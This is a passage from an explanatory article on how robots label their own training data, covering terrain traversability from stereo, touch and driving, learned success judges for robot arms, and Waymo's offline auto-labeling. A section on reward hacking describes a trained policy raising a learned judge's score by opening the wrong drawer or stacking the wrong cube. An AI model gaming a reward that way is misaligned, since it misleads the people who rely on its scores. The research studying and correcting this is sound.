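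The student probably outperformed stereo by averaging out stereo's random errors, but a student can do that and still learn the systematic ones. Suppose 90% of a course is dirt and 10% is drivable tall grass, and stereo mislabels a random 20% of the dirt patches and 70% of the grass patches. Stereo is then wrong on 25% of all patches (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%). A student that learns the most common label for each kind of ground is wrong on only 10% of all patches, but it mislabels all of the grass. Hadsell's result is therefore good evidence that many stereo errors were random, but it doesn't show that the student had no systematic errors.

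The robot's map had the same limitation. Before planning a route, the robot added up the student's probabilities for each place over successive images. This smoothed out labels that changed from one image to the next, but it didn't correct a patch that the student got wrong every time.

Hadsell cautions that the person who labeled the check set "has nothing but visual cues" to go on. The student also worked from appearance, whereas stereo measured shape. If a shrub looked like open ground but stood well above it, the person and the student could both have labeled it ground, and stereo's correct label would have been counted as an error. Such cases may account for some of the student's lead over stereo. The check set could expose stereo errors that were obvious to the eye, but only driving could show whether the robot would get through a given clump of grass.

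### Four courses

In Hadsell's field tests, the robot drove on four courses. On three, she compared the robot with and without long-range vision, and on the fourth she compared it against the baseline program.

| Course | Without long-range vision | With long-range vision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow path through scrubby woods | 321 s, 3 interventions | 155.5 s, none |
| 2. Wide path past a dead end | 196.1 s, 1 intervention | 142.2 s, none |
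| 3. Short route through picnic areas | 123.7 s, none | 108.7 s, none |
| 4. Long route around tall grass | 503.8 s, 1 intervention (baseline) | 254.2 s, none |

On the first course, the robot without long-range vision kept getting tangled in dry scrub beside the path. On the second, it turned into the dead end and a person had to drive it out. On the fourth, the robot running the baseline program drove straight to the impassable grass and worked its way along the edge, while the robot with long-range vision planned a route around the grass from far away.

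The results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the value of learning. Without long-range vision, the robot detected obstacles only to 5 m, although its stereo labeler worked to about 12 m. Some of the gain may have come from detecting obstacles between 5 and 12 m, which stereo can do without a student. A robot with 12 m stereo and no learning would have been a better comparison.

The fourth course has a different problem, because the baseline differed from the NYU software in much more than its vision. *A Multi-Range Architecture for Collision-Free Off-Road Robot Navigation*, by Sermanet, Hadsell and colleagues, reports results from what looks like the third course with the baseline included. The baseline took 364.6 seconds on average. The NYU robot took 123.7 seconds with its vision limited to 5 m, so nearly all of its advantage there came from faster control and better planning.

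They also report a second run with long-range vision on that course, which took 119 seconds, compared with 108.7 for the run in Hadsell's table. Including it reduces the average saving from 15 seconds to about 10. There was only one run without long-range vision for comparison. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that they had only "handfuls of runs", because of limited time, flat batteries and failing hardware. The first two courses are stronger evidence for long-range vision, since the robot had to be rescued on both without it.

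### Failures on the course

Better vision could make the robot drive worse by slowing its reactions. An earlier NYU version hit obstacles because its learned model took too long to run. Sermanet and colleagues tested the effect of delay by slowing the control loop on a course with trees, barrels and picnic tables. The robot did best with a delay of 0.36 seconds and crashed repeatedly with a delay of 0.96 seconds.

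The team solved this by running a simple stereo program alongside the learned one. Several times a second, the stereo program checked only the nearest 5 m and steered the robot around any obstacles. This also limited the harm when the learned program mistook an obstacle for open ground, since the robot could still avoid the obstacle at close range.

But the two programs could produce conflicting results. If the long-range map showed an opening where there was a dead end, the robot drove in, detected the obstacle at close range and turned away. Once the obstacle was out of the short-range program's view, the robot followed the long-range map back to the dead end, and it could go around "in loops forever". The team reduced the problem by copying the short-range results into the long-range map.

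DARPA's monthly tests could reveal faults like these because the agency chose the ground and ran the robots. It also gave the teams complete logs so they could work out what had happened. But the tests scored robots on how fast they reached the goal, so a wrong label that caused no delay on that month's course would not have affected the score. The results also could not show how much the learning had contributed. For example, *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* (Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues, 2009) reports that the system it describes, from the research institute SRI, beat all nine other teams in the final blind tests. That system learned about terrain as it drove, but it also had its own mapping, planning and control software.

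In early 2006, when the NYU robot still drove by stereo without a learned model, it drove into a mound of dead leaves during an informal race and dug itself in, spinning its wheels, according to NYU's project page. Stereo can measure the shape of such a mound but not whether it will support a wheel, so a model trained on stereo labels would have had no way to learn which mounds were firm enough to drive on.

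The other incident happened in an official DARPA test. The software treated bumper hits and long wheel slips as evidence of an obstacle. After either one, it marked the spot as impassable in its map and backed the robot up. Near the end of one run the wheels slipped, and the robot recorded hard obstacles that were not there. Contact with the ground gave the robot information the cameras lacked, but the rule for turning it into a label was wrong.

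## Robots that label ground by crossing it

The LAGR robot used bumper hits and wheel slips to add obstacles to its map, but many newer robots get their main labels from contact with the ground. Their software records how each crossing went and uses the result to label earlier photographs of the same ground. This is a form of near-to-far learning, with touch as the short-range signal.

The difficulty is the ground that the robot did not cross, since a detour is poor evidence that a patch is unsafe.

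Suppose the software marks all uncrossed ground as unsafe anyway. Let η(x) again be the true probability that ground with appearance x is safe, and let r be the share of such safe ground that the robot crosses. The probability of a "safe" label is then

η̄(x) = r · η(x).

A model trained on these labels classifies ground as safe only where η̄(x) is above ½. If the robot crosses 10% of the safe grass in its photographs, η̄(x) is at most 0.1 for grass, so the model classifies grass as unsafe even if all of it is safe. If r were the same for every kind of ground, researchers could divide η̄(x) by r to recover η(x). But r varies because drivers avoid some kinds of ground more than others, and nobody can measure it for ground that drivers always avoid.

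*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses a standard alternative called positive-unlabeled learning. Map pixels close to a recorded GPS track count as safe, and all others stay unlabeled. The method estimates the training loss on unsafe ground by taking the loss on all unlabeled ground and subtracting the part safe ground would contribute. This requires an estimate of how much ground is safe and assumes that driven ground is typical of safe ground.

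### Learning from a few minutes of walking

Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, describe a system for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A person steers the robot over good ground for a few minutes, while an onboard computer makes the labels and trains the model. The labels depend on how well the robot keeps to the speed it was told to walk. With a commanded velocity of (v̄ₓ, v̄ᵧ) and a measured velocity of (vₓ, vᵧ), the error is

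e = ½[(v̄ₓ − vₓ)² + (v̄ᵧ − vᵧ)²].

The software smooths this error over time and converts it into a score between 0 (impassable) and 1 (easy to cross):

τ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(e − t))), where the raised expression is the exponent of the natural exponential function.

People choose the steepness k and the midpoint t for each robot. If k is 30 and t is 0.1, a robot that should walk at 1 m/s but only reaches 0.9 m/s has an error of 0.005 and a score of about 0.95. At 0.2 m/s, the error is 0.32 and the score is close to 0.

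The software then projects the robot's track, with its scores, back into photographs from a few moments earlier. It divides each photograph into about 100 segments and gives each segment the average score of the track inside it. A pretrained vision model converts every segment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for segments that look alike. A small network that learns to give a high score to grass the robot has crossed will therefore also give a high score to similar grass nearby.

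For uncrossed segments, the system estimates how familiar they look. Another small network learns to compress and rebuild the lists of numbers, using crossed segments only, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Let L be the rebuilding error for a segment, and let μ and σ be the mean and spread of this error among crossed segments. The confidence c is 1 if L is below μ, and otherwise

c = exp(−(L − μ)² / (2(mσ)²)),

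where m is a setting that people choose. The training loss for a segment with predicted score p is

(p − τ)² if the robot crossed it, and (1 − c) · p² if it did not.

Frey and colleagues set m to 2. An uncrossed tree trunk with an error 4σ above the mean then has a confidence of about 0.14. Training pulls its score toward 0 with 86% of full weight, so the robot can learn to avoid trees without touching one. Uncrossed grass that looks like crossed grass has a confidence near 1, so it adds almost nothing to the loss and keeps the score learned from similar grass that the robot crossed.

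The method still assumes that unfamiliar ground is bad, so it could wrongly reject a wooden boardwalk. It could also accept a bog that looks like firm grass. Other systems apply a similar assumption more strictly. *STONE Dataset* (2026) fits a bell curve to the shape of the crossed ground and labels everything outside the curve's 95% region non-traversable. Even if the uncrossed ground had the same distribution of shapes, this rule would reject about 5% of it. In a simulated scene with steep slopes on both sides of a path, the method in *I Move Therefore I Learn* (2025) marked only the path as navigable.

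In field tests, Wild Visual Navigation worked well after little training. A person steered ANYmal through a wood for two minutes, and the robot then reached all eight goals the operator had chosen behind trees. In a park, after less than two minutes of training on a footpath, the robot followed the path in three runs of 0.5 to 1.4 km. The operator guided it at intersections and took over where it mistook muddy patches for the path. In one run, the team loosened the settings for unfamiliar ground, and the robot headed onto muddy grass.

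ANYmal can walk on grass, but in the park runs it avoided the grass because the operator had kept to the path. Frey and colleagues present this as a way to teach the robot a preference, which is useful if the operator intends it. But the labels do not distinguish ground that the robot cannot cross from ground that the operator happened to avoid.

In *Wild Visual Navigation* (2024), Mattamala, Frey and colleagues extended the system to several cameras. In a seven-minute session that began in a laboratory and ended outdoors, the model correctly marked windows and closed glass doors as impassable, while a map based on shape marked them as passable. However, Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the speed signal does not capture every way a robot interacts with the ground. For example, a robot might keep its speed on ground that shakes it badly.

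### A small check set reverses the ranking

Frey and colleagues marked 209 test images by hand, following an experienced operator's judgment of where the robot could safely go. They tested the full method and a simple version that counted all uncrossed ground as unsafe against both the robot's own labels and the human ones.

| Site | Robot's labels: simple version | Robot's labels: full method | Human labels: simple version | Human labels: full method |
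|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 87.5% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 81.1% |
| Forest | 90.2% | 85.3% | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| Grassland | 87.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% | 78.2% |

A team that had only the robot's labels would have chosen the simple version at all three sites. That version did worse on the human labels, by 8 to 16 percentage points, because it rejected too much ground. As in Hadsell's check set, the human annotators judged the ground by its appearance, but these annotators knew what the robot could do. The check took far less human labeling than training would have, and it revealed an error that was not visible from the robot's labels alone.

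### Models with no experience of failure

When a robot is driven carefully, it collects almost no examples of bad ground. In *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, Jia, Li and How (2025) tested WayFASTER, among other systems. WayFASTER learns from the ratio of achieved to commanded speed, a signal much like ANYmal's. Its training data included tall grass, roots and branches, but no deliberate collisions with trees. In the field, it failed all 12 short runs on courses with tree trunks and reached the goal in only 1 of 15 runs overall. In simulation, it treated a tree and a fallen log as passable, and the researchers attribute the errors to the lack of collisions in the training data.

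A system that relied on shape made the opposite mistake, often getting stuck in front of tall grass it could have crossed, and succeeded in 4 of 15 runs. Jia and colleagues' system succeeded in 13. It learned bumpiness from driving and the shape of the ground from lidar, a laser scanner, so the lidar could provide evidence about trees that driving had not. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the systems also planned their routes differently. The small training set, with fewer than 2,000 samples, probably hurt WayFASTER too.

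Another response is to create the missing examples of failure artificially. In *SyNeT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to paint obstacles such as logs, boxes and people into 20% of the training photographs, and labeled the obstacles impassable. On human-labeled off-road images, the share of unsafe ground that a model rated as safe fell modestly, from 10.0% to 8.7% in one system and from 9.7% to 8.3% in another. The researchers also propose using painted obstacles to test models without human labels, but a model trained on such obstacles may recognize them more easily than real ones. People also choose which objects to paint, so a hazard that nobody thought of would be missing from both the training and the test.

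### Crashes and takeovers as labels

A robot can also collect real failures. In *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a 17 kg wheeled robot drove semi-randomly for 42 hours, 34 in urban areas and 8 off-road. Software then labeled the collisions and bumps in the recordings. Off-road, a sudden drop in the motion sensor's readings counted as a collision. In town, detecting a nearby obstacle with lidar counted as one instead, so that the robot would not damage property. The team did not use the lidar rule off-road because grass registered as an obstacle.

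BADGR's model learned to predict collisions and bumps from a camera image and a planned series of movements. People then decided how much each should count against a route. In town, BADGR and a lidar-based system both reached the goal in all 25 runs, but BADGR's average bumpiness score was 8.7 and the lidar-based system's was 13.3. Off-road, the lidar-based system sometimes did not move because it was surrounded by grass, while BADGR had learned that some tall grass was passable. BADGR failed every trial in a new area, then succeeded in every trial after collecting three more hours of data there.

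This gives the model real examples of bad ground, but only for failures that the robot can survive and its sensors can detect. Kahn and colleagues state that their method assumes crashing is acceptable. A person still had to reset the robot after failures such as flipping over.

In *LaND* (2020), the same three researchers, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, also used a person's judgment as the label. A person carrying a remote control followed a sidewalk robot and took over when it hit an obstacle or entered a street or driveway, or was about to do so. The model learned to predict which steering commands would lead to a takeover. A motion sensor could not have provided these labels, because driveways are usually smooth. The data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 takeovers, about one every 9 m.

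On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 m between takeovers, compared with 13.4 m for a model that imitated the driving data. In a separate test, further training on 1.3 km of sidewalk raised the average on that stretch from 101 m to 218 m. This is a closed loop, but the model's mistakes take the robot to places where a person corrects them. Needless caution is harder to correct, because a robot that avoids safe ground may never prompt a takeover. Someone also has to watch the robot all the time, which the researchers call tedious and costly. Car companies can collect takeover data from drivers who are already in the car.

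*Do You Know the Way?* (2025) describes a robot that asks a person for help only when the ground looks unfamiliar. According to *Evaluating Depth-Augmented Visual Features for Cross-Dataset Lunar Traversability Estimation* (2026), the person compares two points in an image and decides which is easier to cross, or calls them equal. In simulation, a version that began with no labels reached its goal in 90% to 100% of runs. Each run took about two minutes, including about a minute of labeling. A version trained beforehand on 4,858 images always reached its goal and took about a minute. Because it can ask a person, the robot doesn't have to guess that unfamiliar ground is bad. But it can ask only if it recognizes the ground as unfamiliar, so it would not ask about a bog that looks like ordinary grass.

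### One driven path, three sets of labels

FLINT, the September 2026 study by Bonilla and colleagues, compared three ways to turn the same driven path into labels:

- **Driven strip only.** The strip that the wheels will cover in the next two seconds is safe. The software picks unsafe examples from outside a margin around it.
- **Whole regions.** A segmentation model called SAM3 outlines regions that match words such as "dirt trail" or "tall grass". If a region overlaps the driven strip by at least 5%, all of it is safe. Most other regions stay unlabeled.
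- **Clusters.** A model called STEGO groups parts of the image that look alike, and the overlap with the driven strip determines each group's label.

The team trained four small networks, one on each of the three sets of labels and one on human-labeled images, all using the same pretrained vision model. Each network then guided a Clearpath Husky robot over the same route on the same day, with the same route planner.

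| Training labels | Autonomy | Interventions | Longest stretch without one | Offline score | Driven-cost percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole regions | 99.0% | 3 | 398 m | 0.956 | 13.9 |
| Clusters | 97.7% | 3 | 810 m | 0.948 | 16.6 |
| Human labels | 96.3% | 7 | 280 m | 0.985 | 15.0 |
| Driven strip only | 87.5% | 8 | 197 m | 0.639 | 22.1 |

The offline score is the probability that a model rates a random safe pixel above a random unsafe one. It is measured on human-labeled data that none of the models had trained on, and guessing would score 0.5. The driven-cost percentile compares the cost a model assigns to the path the robot took with the costs of 100 random alternatives, and a lower percentile is better.

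In Bonilla and colleagues' results, these two measures rank the best three models in different orders, although they write that the order is the same and treat this as corroboration. The human-labeled model comes first offline but second on driven cost, behind the model trained on whole regions. The three self-labeled models do keep the same order on both measures, which is weaker agreement. The driven-cost measure is also partly circular, because the planner used each model's costs to choose the path.

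One run per model is weak evidence that the gap between 3 and 7 interventions reflects a real difference between the models. If two models had the same underlying rate, ten interventions would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time by chance, and eleven would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time. The counts also mix takeovers for dangerous misjudgments of the ground with small corrections at sharp turns that the planner could not resolve. Bonilla and colleagues acknowledge the limits of testing on one route on one day.

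The finding that strip-only labels work poorly is better supported. The model trained on them came last on every measure, and Frey and colleagues found a similar problem when they counted all uncrossed ground as unsafe.

### Labels fit the robot that made them

A vehicle heavy enough to flatten brush may label brush as safe to cross. That label is correct for the vehicle, so cleaning the data would not remove it, and it would match a check set based on what the vehicle can cross. The error appears only when a robot that cannot flatten brush uses the label.

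Bonilla and colleagues warn about this transfer, but they write that self-labeling beat human labels when "deployed on the platform that generated its own labels". However, the self-made labels in their test came from a different vehicle, through a public collection of drives. *TartanDrive 2.0* (2024) states that its creators recorded the drives with a Yamaha Viking, an all-terrain vehicle much larger than the Husky. The labels transferred well enough on this route, but a route with more brush might have given a different result.

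Jia and colleagues also moved labels between robots, from a Husky to a smaller Scout Mini, and saw no clear loss in performance. They explain that the ground has the same shape for both robots, and that their planner needs only the relative bumpiness of the ground. Yet on a longer route of about 370 m, the Scout Mini needed eight interventions, five of them because its tires slipped on wet ground. The researchers blame the tires and suggest adding wet ground to the training data. The Husky's labels for shape and bumpiness would not have shown where the Scout Mini's tires would slip.

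Labels are harder to interpret when nobody knows which vehicle made them. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* uses GPS tracks from unknown vehicles and assumes only that the ground was passable for whatever made each track. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) gives the model a profile of the robot, so the same photograph can produce different traversability ratings for different robots. The profile should help if the training data covers robots with similar abilities, but it cannot supply experience that no robot in the data has had.

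*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) trains a model on a rover's own driving over hundreds of Martian days, so the labels reflect what that rover can cross. Labeling the terrain this way by hand would be impractical. But no one on Mars can free a stuck rover, so its operators have good reason to avoid dangerous ground, and the driving records probably contain few examples of the failures that the model most needs to predict.

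## Robot arms that judge their own success

A motion sensor can detect rough ground, but no simple sensor can detect whether a shirt is folded or a cup is on the right shelf. When a robot arm learns by practice, a person usually watches each attempt and marks it a success or failure, or engineers write a scoring rule for that one task. To avoid both, researchers train a model to predict from camera images how close the arm is to finishing, and use the prediction as the reward. This model supplies the labels used to train the *policy*, the model that chooses the arm's movements.

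### A reward from the predicted time to the goal

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The researchers started with a model pretrained on images and text from the web, then trained it on recordings of robots reaching goals, mostly under human control. The model learned to imitate the recorded movements and to predict how many time steps remained until the goal. The prediction task needed no extra labeling, because software can count the steps left in a recording.

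Let d(o, g) be the predicted number of steps from camera image o to goal g. The reward for a movement at time t is the drop in this number:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the arm knocks a block away and the prediction rises from 37 to 45, the reward is −8. Practice then runs in a loop:

1. The software picks an instruction, such as moving one block to another, and the arm attempts it.
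2. The attempt ends when the judge predicts that almost no steps remain, when time runs out, or when the operator stops it.
3. The judge scores every movement in the recording. Each movement also gets credit for later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.
4. After collecting enough attempts, the software makes high-scoring movements more likely, discards the data and starts again.

The judge and the policy start from versions of the same model, but the researchers froze the judge during practice, so the policy's new mistakes could not change it. The loop is still closed, because the policy determines which scenes the judge scores. Without the discount, the rewards in an attempt add up to the judge's first prediction minus its last. An arm could therefore earn nearly the full reward by reaching a scene that the judge wrongly scores as a finished task.

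The researchers tested the method on real arms that push objects around a table.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing one block to another | 62–63% | 87–88% | About 20 hours on 3 or 4 robots |
| Pushing a banana to a given place | 63% | 85% | About 8 hours on 2 robots |

In the block experiments, one operator looked after all the robots and gave no success labels. The operator reset a table when a block fell off or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for a few minutes. The robots' practice added only about 3% to the number of block-to-block attempts in the full set of human recordings. The banana was new to both the policy and the judge. It tends to spin when the arm pushes it in the wrong place, and the policy learned to push it at the middle or the tips.

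The method depends on what the cameras show. In a simulated task, the arm had to push a peg fully into a socket, but the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end. The researchers added a bonus based on the simulator's record, which a real robot would not have. They also found that success can peak and then fall as practice continues. Because the judge's reward could keep rising during that fall, someone needs a separate measure of success to know when to stop.

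### Keeping people as the judges

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence whose robots fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. People still label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over the controls to correct a mistake.

This system also has a model that predicts the time left until success, but the researchers retrain it on the robot's own attempts, with a large penalty for those labeled as failures. If the robot fails in a new way, the labels can correct the model. Google's judge is frozen, so it can't be corrected this way.

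The labeling takes work. Box assembly produced 1,920 attempts to label, from two rounds that each included 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. People could also make the standard for success stricter. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up, and the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met the standard 97% of the time.

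Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system is "not fully autonomous", because people label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behavior and finds that scores that take less effort to produce, arrive faster or come more often tend to be weaker evidence that the robot did its task.

### How often learned judges are wrong

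*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 2,831 robot videos. Each model scored the robot's progress from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The most accurate was the researchers' own RoboReward 8B, which was off by an average of 0.67 points. GPT-5 was off by 0.81, Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91, and the weakest model by 1.61. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

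The average masks large differences between settings. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.28 on one group of videos to 1.79 on another. The average also does not distinguish false successes from false failures, or large errors from small ones. A judge that is off by four points on a fifth of the videos has the same average error, 0.8, as one that is off by one point on four-fifths of them.

Lee and colleagues had people check every score in the benchmark, showed them GPT-5 mini's reasoning about each score, and dropped the examples the checkers rejected. This may have favored GPT-5 mini, which came second.

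Lee and colleagues also trained a real arm with rewards from three sources and ran 20 test trials per task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini's errors included a score of 5 for a drawer that stayed closed and a 2 for one that the arm had opened. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the closed-drawer video, its description had the gripper grasping the handle and pulling, although the video showed no secure grip. The model seems to have described what usually happens instead of what happened in this video.

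In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) counted false successes while training an arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. With RoboReward as the judge, there were 6 real successes and 45 false ones, often because the arm had handled the wrong object. With their own judge, also called Robometer, there were 18 real successes and no false ones. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because its designers built it to score finished attempts and Liang and colleagues needed scores during an attempt.

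### Why a false success does more harm

A false failure denies the robot a reward it earned, which usually slows learning. A false success rewards a failed attempt, so the robot repeats that behavior more often. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that a false success also enters the training data as a good example, with nothing to show that the attempt failed.

False successes can also outnumber real ones when the robot usually fails. Let s be the robot's true success rate, f the share of failures that the judge rewards, and m the share of successes that it misses. The share of rewarded attempts that were real successes is

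s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f].

For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| True success rate (s) | False-success rate (f) | False-failure rate (m) | Real successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

In the top row, the judge is right 90% of the time, yet half of its rewards go to failures. Tripling the false-failure rate lowers the share of rewards that go to real successes only to 44%, while tripling the false-success rate lowers it to 25%. The same judge's rewards are much more reliable once the robot succeeds half the time, so they are least reliable when the robot is starting to practice.

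The result of further practice depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. Suppose the robot copies its rewarded attempts in the same proportions and then practices again, and the judge misses 10% of successes throughout. In the random case, the judge also rewards a random 10% of failures. In the systematic case, it rewards every failure of one kind, such as holding the toy just above the towel, and rejects all other failures. The rewarded kind makes up 10% of failures at the start.

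| Rounds of copying | Random errors: true success | Random errors: success according to the judge | Systematic error: true success | Systematic error: success according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 47% | 95% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% | 45% | 96% |

When the judge's errors are random, each round multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by (1 − m)/f, which is 9 here, so the robot soon learns the task. When the error is systematic, the failures that the judge rejects disappear after one round, but the failures it rewards remain and slowly displace real successes. Even so, the judge's own figures look better with the systematic error than with random errors.

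Liang and colleagues saw something similar when an arm had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put on the lid. Before training, the arm tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave these attempts the highest score. After training with RoboReward, the arm still often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%. When the arm was trained with Robometer instead, its success rate rose to 70%.

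*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested false successes and false failures separately by corrupting a detector that signaled when a robot system should move on to its next command. Errors at a rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false successes hurt performance badly, while false failures had a moderate effect. But the errors were independent from moment to moment, so a later check could usually correct a false failure. A real detector might miss the same success repeatedly. If a judge used for training always missed one valid way of doing a task, the robot would learn to avoid that method.

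### A policy that learned to open the wrong drawer

*Reward hacking* means raising the training score without accomplishing the intended task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) documented a case with Robometer, the judge that had produced no false successes in the bowl test. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer while the upper one was already partly open. The table compares training on Robometer's scores with training on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer opened.

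| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A team that watched only the success rate would have seen Robometer's training working. RoboReward 8B had much the same effect as Robometer.

The behavior carried over to a real arm. Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. The 95% interval for the gap between the two trained versions is wide, at about 4 to 25 points.

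The arm did not have to discover a new trick, because it already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of simulated attempts. Robometer gave these attempts an average score of 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.64 for real successes, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. For training that maximizes reward while keeping the policy close to its starting behavior, the best policy satisfies

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

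where r is the attempt's score and a smaller β allows larger changes. Under light training, any outcome with an above-average score becomes more common. As a rough illustration, set β to 0.5 and give every attempt the average score for its outcome. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen, as long as it scores the wrong drawer well above the arm's other failures.

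An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was higher because the robot made little progress in most other failures, which made them easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. A team records the untrained policy's attempts, has people or a simulator label the outcomes, and compares the judge's average score for each type of outcome. If a type of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace, training will probably make it more common. The prediction held in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made it beforehand. In one of these, the arm had to stack a red cube, but a similar cube stood in a spot where Robometer scored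 stacks higher. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%.

The check used 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for people to label by hand, while a single training run used 5,040. The check can only catch types of failure that someone has thought to label separately.

The researchers also found a way to correct the reward without human labels. After each simulated attempt, the software moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting place, redrew the images and had Robometer score the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer then received little reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as those trained on the original scores. The correction works only for training in simulation, because a real camera cannot show how the scene would have looked if the other objects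 had not moved.

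## Waymo's automatic labeling of recorded drives

A robot arm's learned judge often uses the same camera images as the arm, but a self-driving company can give its labeler a large advantage over the car by labeling a drive after it ends. In *auto-labeling*, a large offline model labels the recording, and the company uses those labels to train smaller models that can run in the car.

When the offline model labels a frame, it can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If a van is half hidden behind a truck and comes into full view three seconds later, the model can use the later view to place the van correctly in the earlier frames. It also has no time limit, so it can be much larger and slower than a model that has to react to traffic.

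Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a method of this kind in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Its labeler draws a three-dimensional box around each vehicle and pedestrian in a lidar recording. The labeler learned from 798 human-labeled recordings of about 20 seconds each. Waymo has since moved to larger models, but the 2021 method produced a public dataset that outside researchers could check.

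### From laser points to boxes

The lidar scans the scene ten times a second, and each scan is one frame. The labeler works in four steps:

1. A neural network looks for objects in each frame, using the laser points from that frame and the four before it. It repeats the search with the scene rotated to ten different angles and blends the results.
2. Tracking software links boxes in successive frames that seem to belong to the same object. This gives each object a track through the recording.
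3. A simple classifier separates parked vehicles from moving ones. It uses the variation in the position of the box and the distance between the first box and the last, and is right more than 99% of the time. The software treats all pedestrians as moving, because people who stand still still move their arms and heads.
4. A second set of networks refines each track. For a parked vehicle, the software overlays the laser points from every frame, starts from the detector's most confident box and fits one box for the whole recording. For a moving object, it fits a new box in each frame, using the laser points from two frames on either side and the boxes from up to 50 frames on either side.

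On one graphics processor, detection took about 15 minutes for a 20-second recording, or 45 times as long as the drive. Refinement added 25 seconds.

### What hindsight added

Qi and colleagues scored a box by its overlap with the human-drawn one:

overlap = volume inside both boxes / volume inside either box.

If a box for a 4.8 m car is the right size but sits a distance d too far forward, the overlap is (4.8 − d)/(4.8 + d). A threshold of 0.7 allows an error of about 85 cm, and a threshold of 0.8 about 53 cm. The table gives average precision, which rises to a maximum of 100 as a system finds more of the real objects and adds fewer false ones.

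| System | Vehicles, overlap 0.7 | Vehicles, overlap 0.8 | Pedestrians, overlap 0.5 | Pedestrians, overlap 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN, a leading onboard detector | 70.5 | 39.2 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| Waymo's detector, one frame | 74.6 | 43.3 | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| Waymo's detector, five frames and ten angles | 79.7 | 49.4 | 81.8 | 60.6 |
| Full auto-labeler | 84.5 | 57.8 | 82.9 | 63.7 |

The full system's lead over the detectors was largest for vehicles at the stricter threshold. For pedestrians, tracking and refinement added only about one point at the looser threshold.

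To measure how much future frames contributed, Qi and colleagues trained versions of the refinement step that could use only the past. The share of boxes that passed the 0.8 threshold fell from 56.9% to 49.2% for parked vehicles and from 65.8% to 62.7% for moving vehicles. Much of the benefit for parked vehicles came from choosing the best view. A version that used laser points from a single frame, but could take its starting box from anywhere in the recording, reached 50.3%, slightly more than the version with all the past frames.

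### Twelve people relabel five recordings

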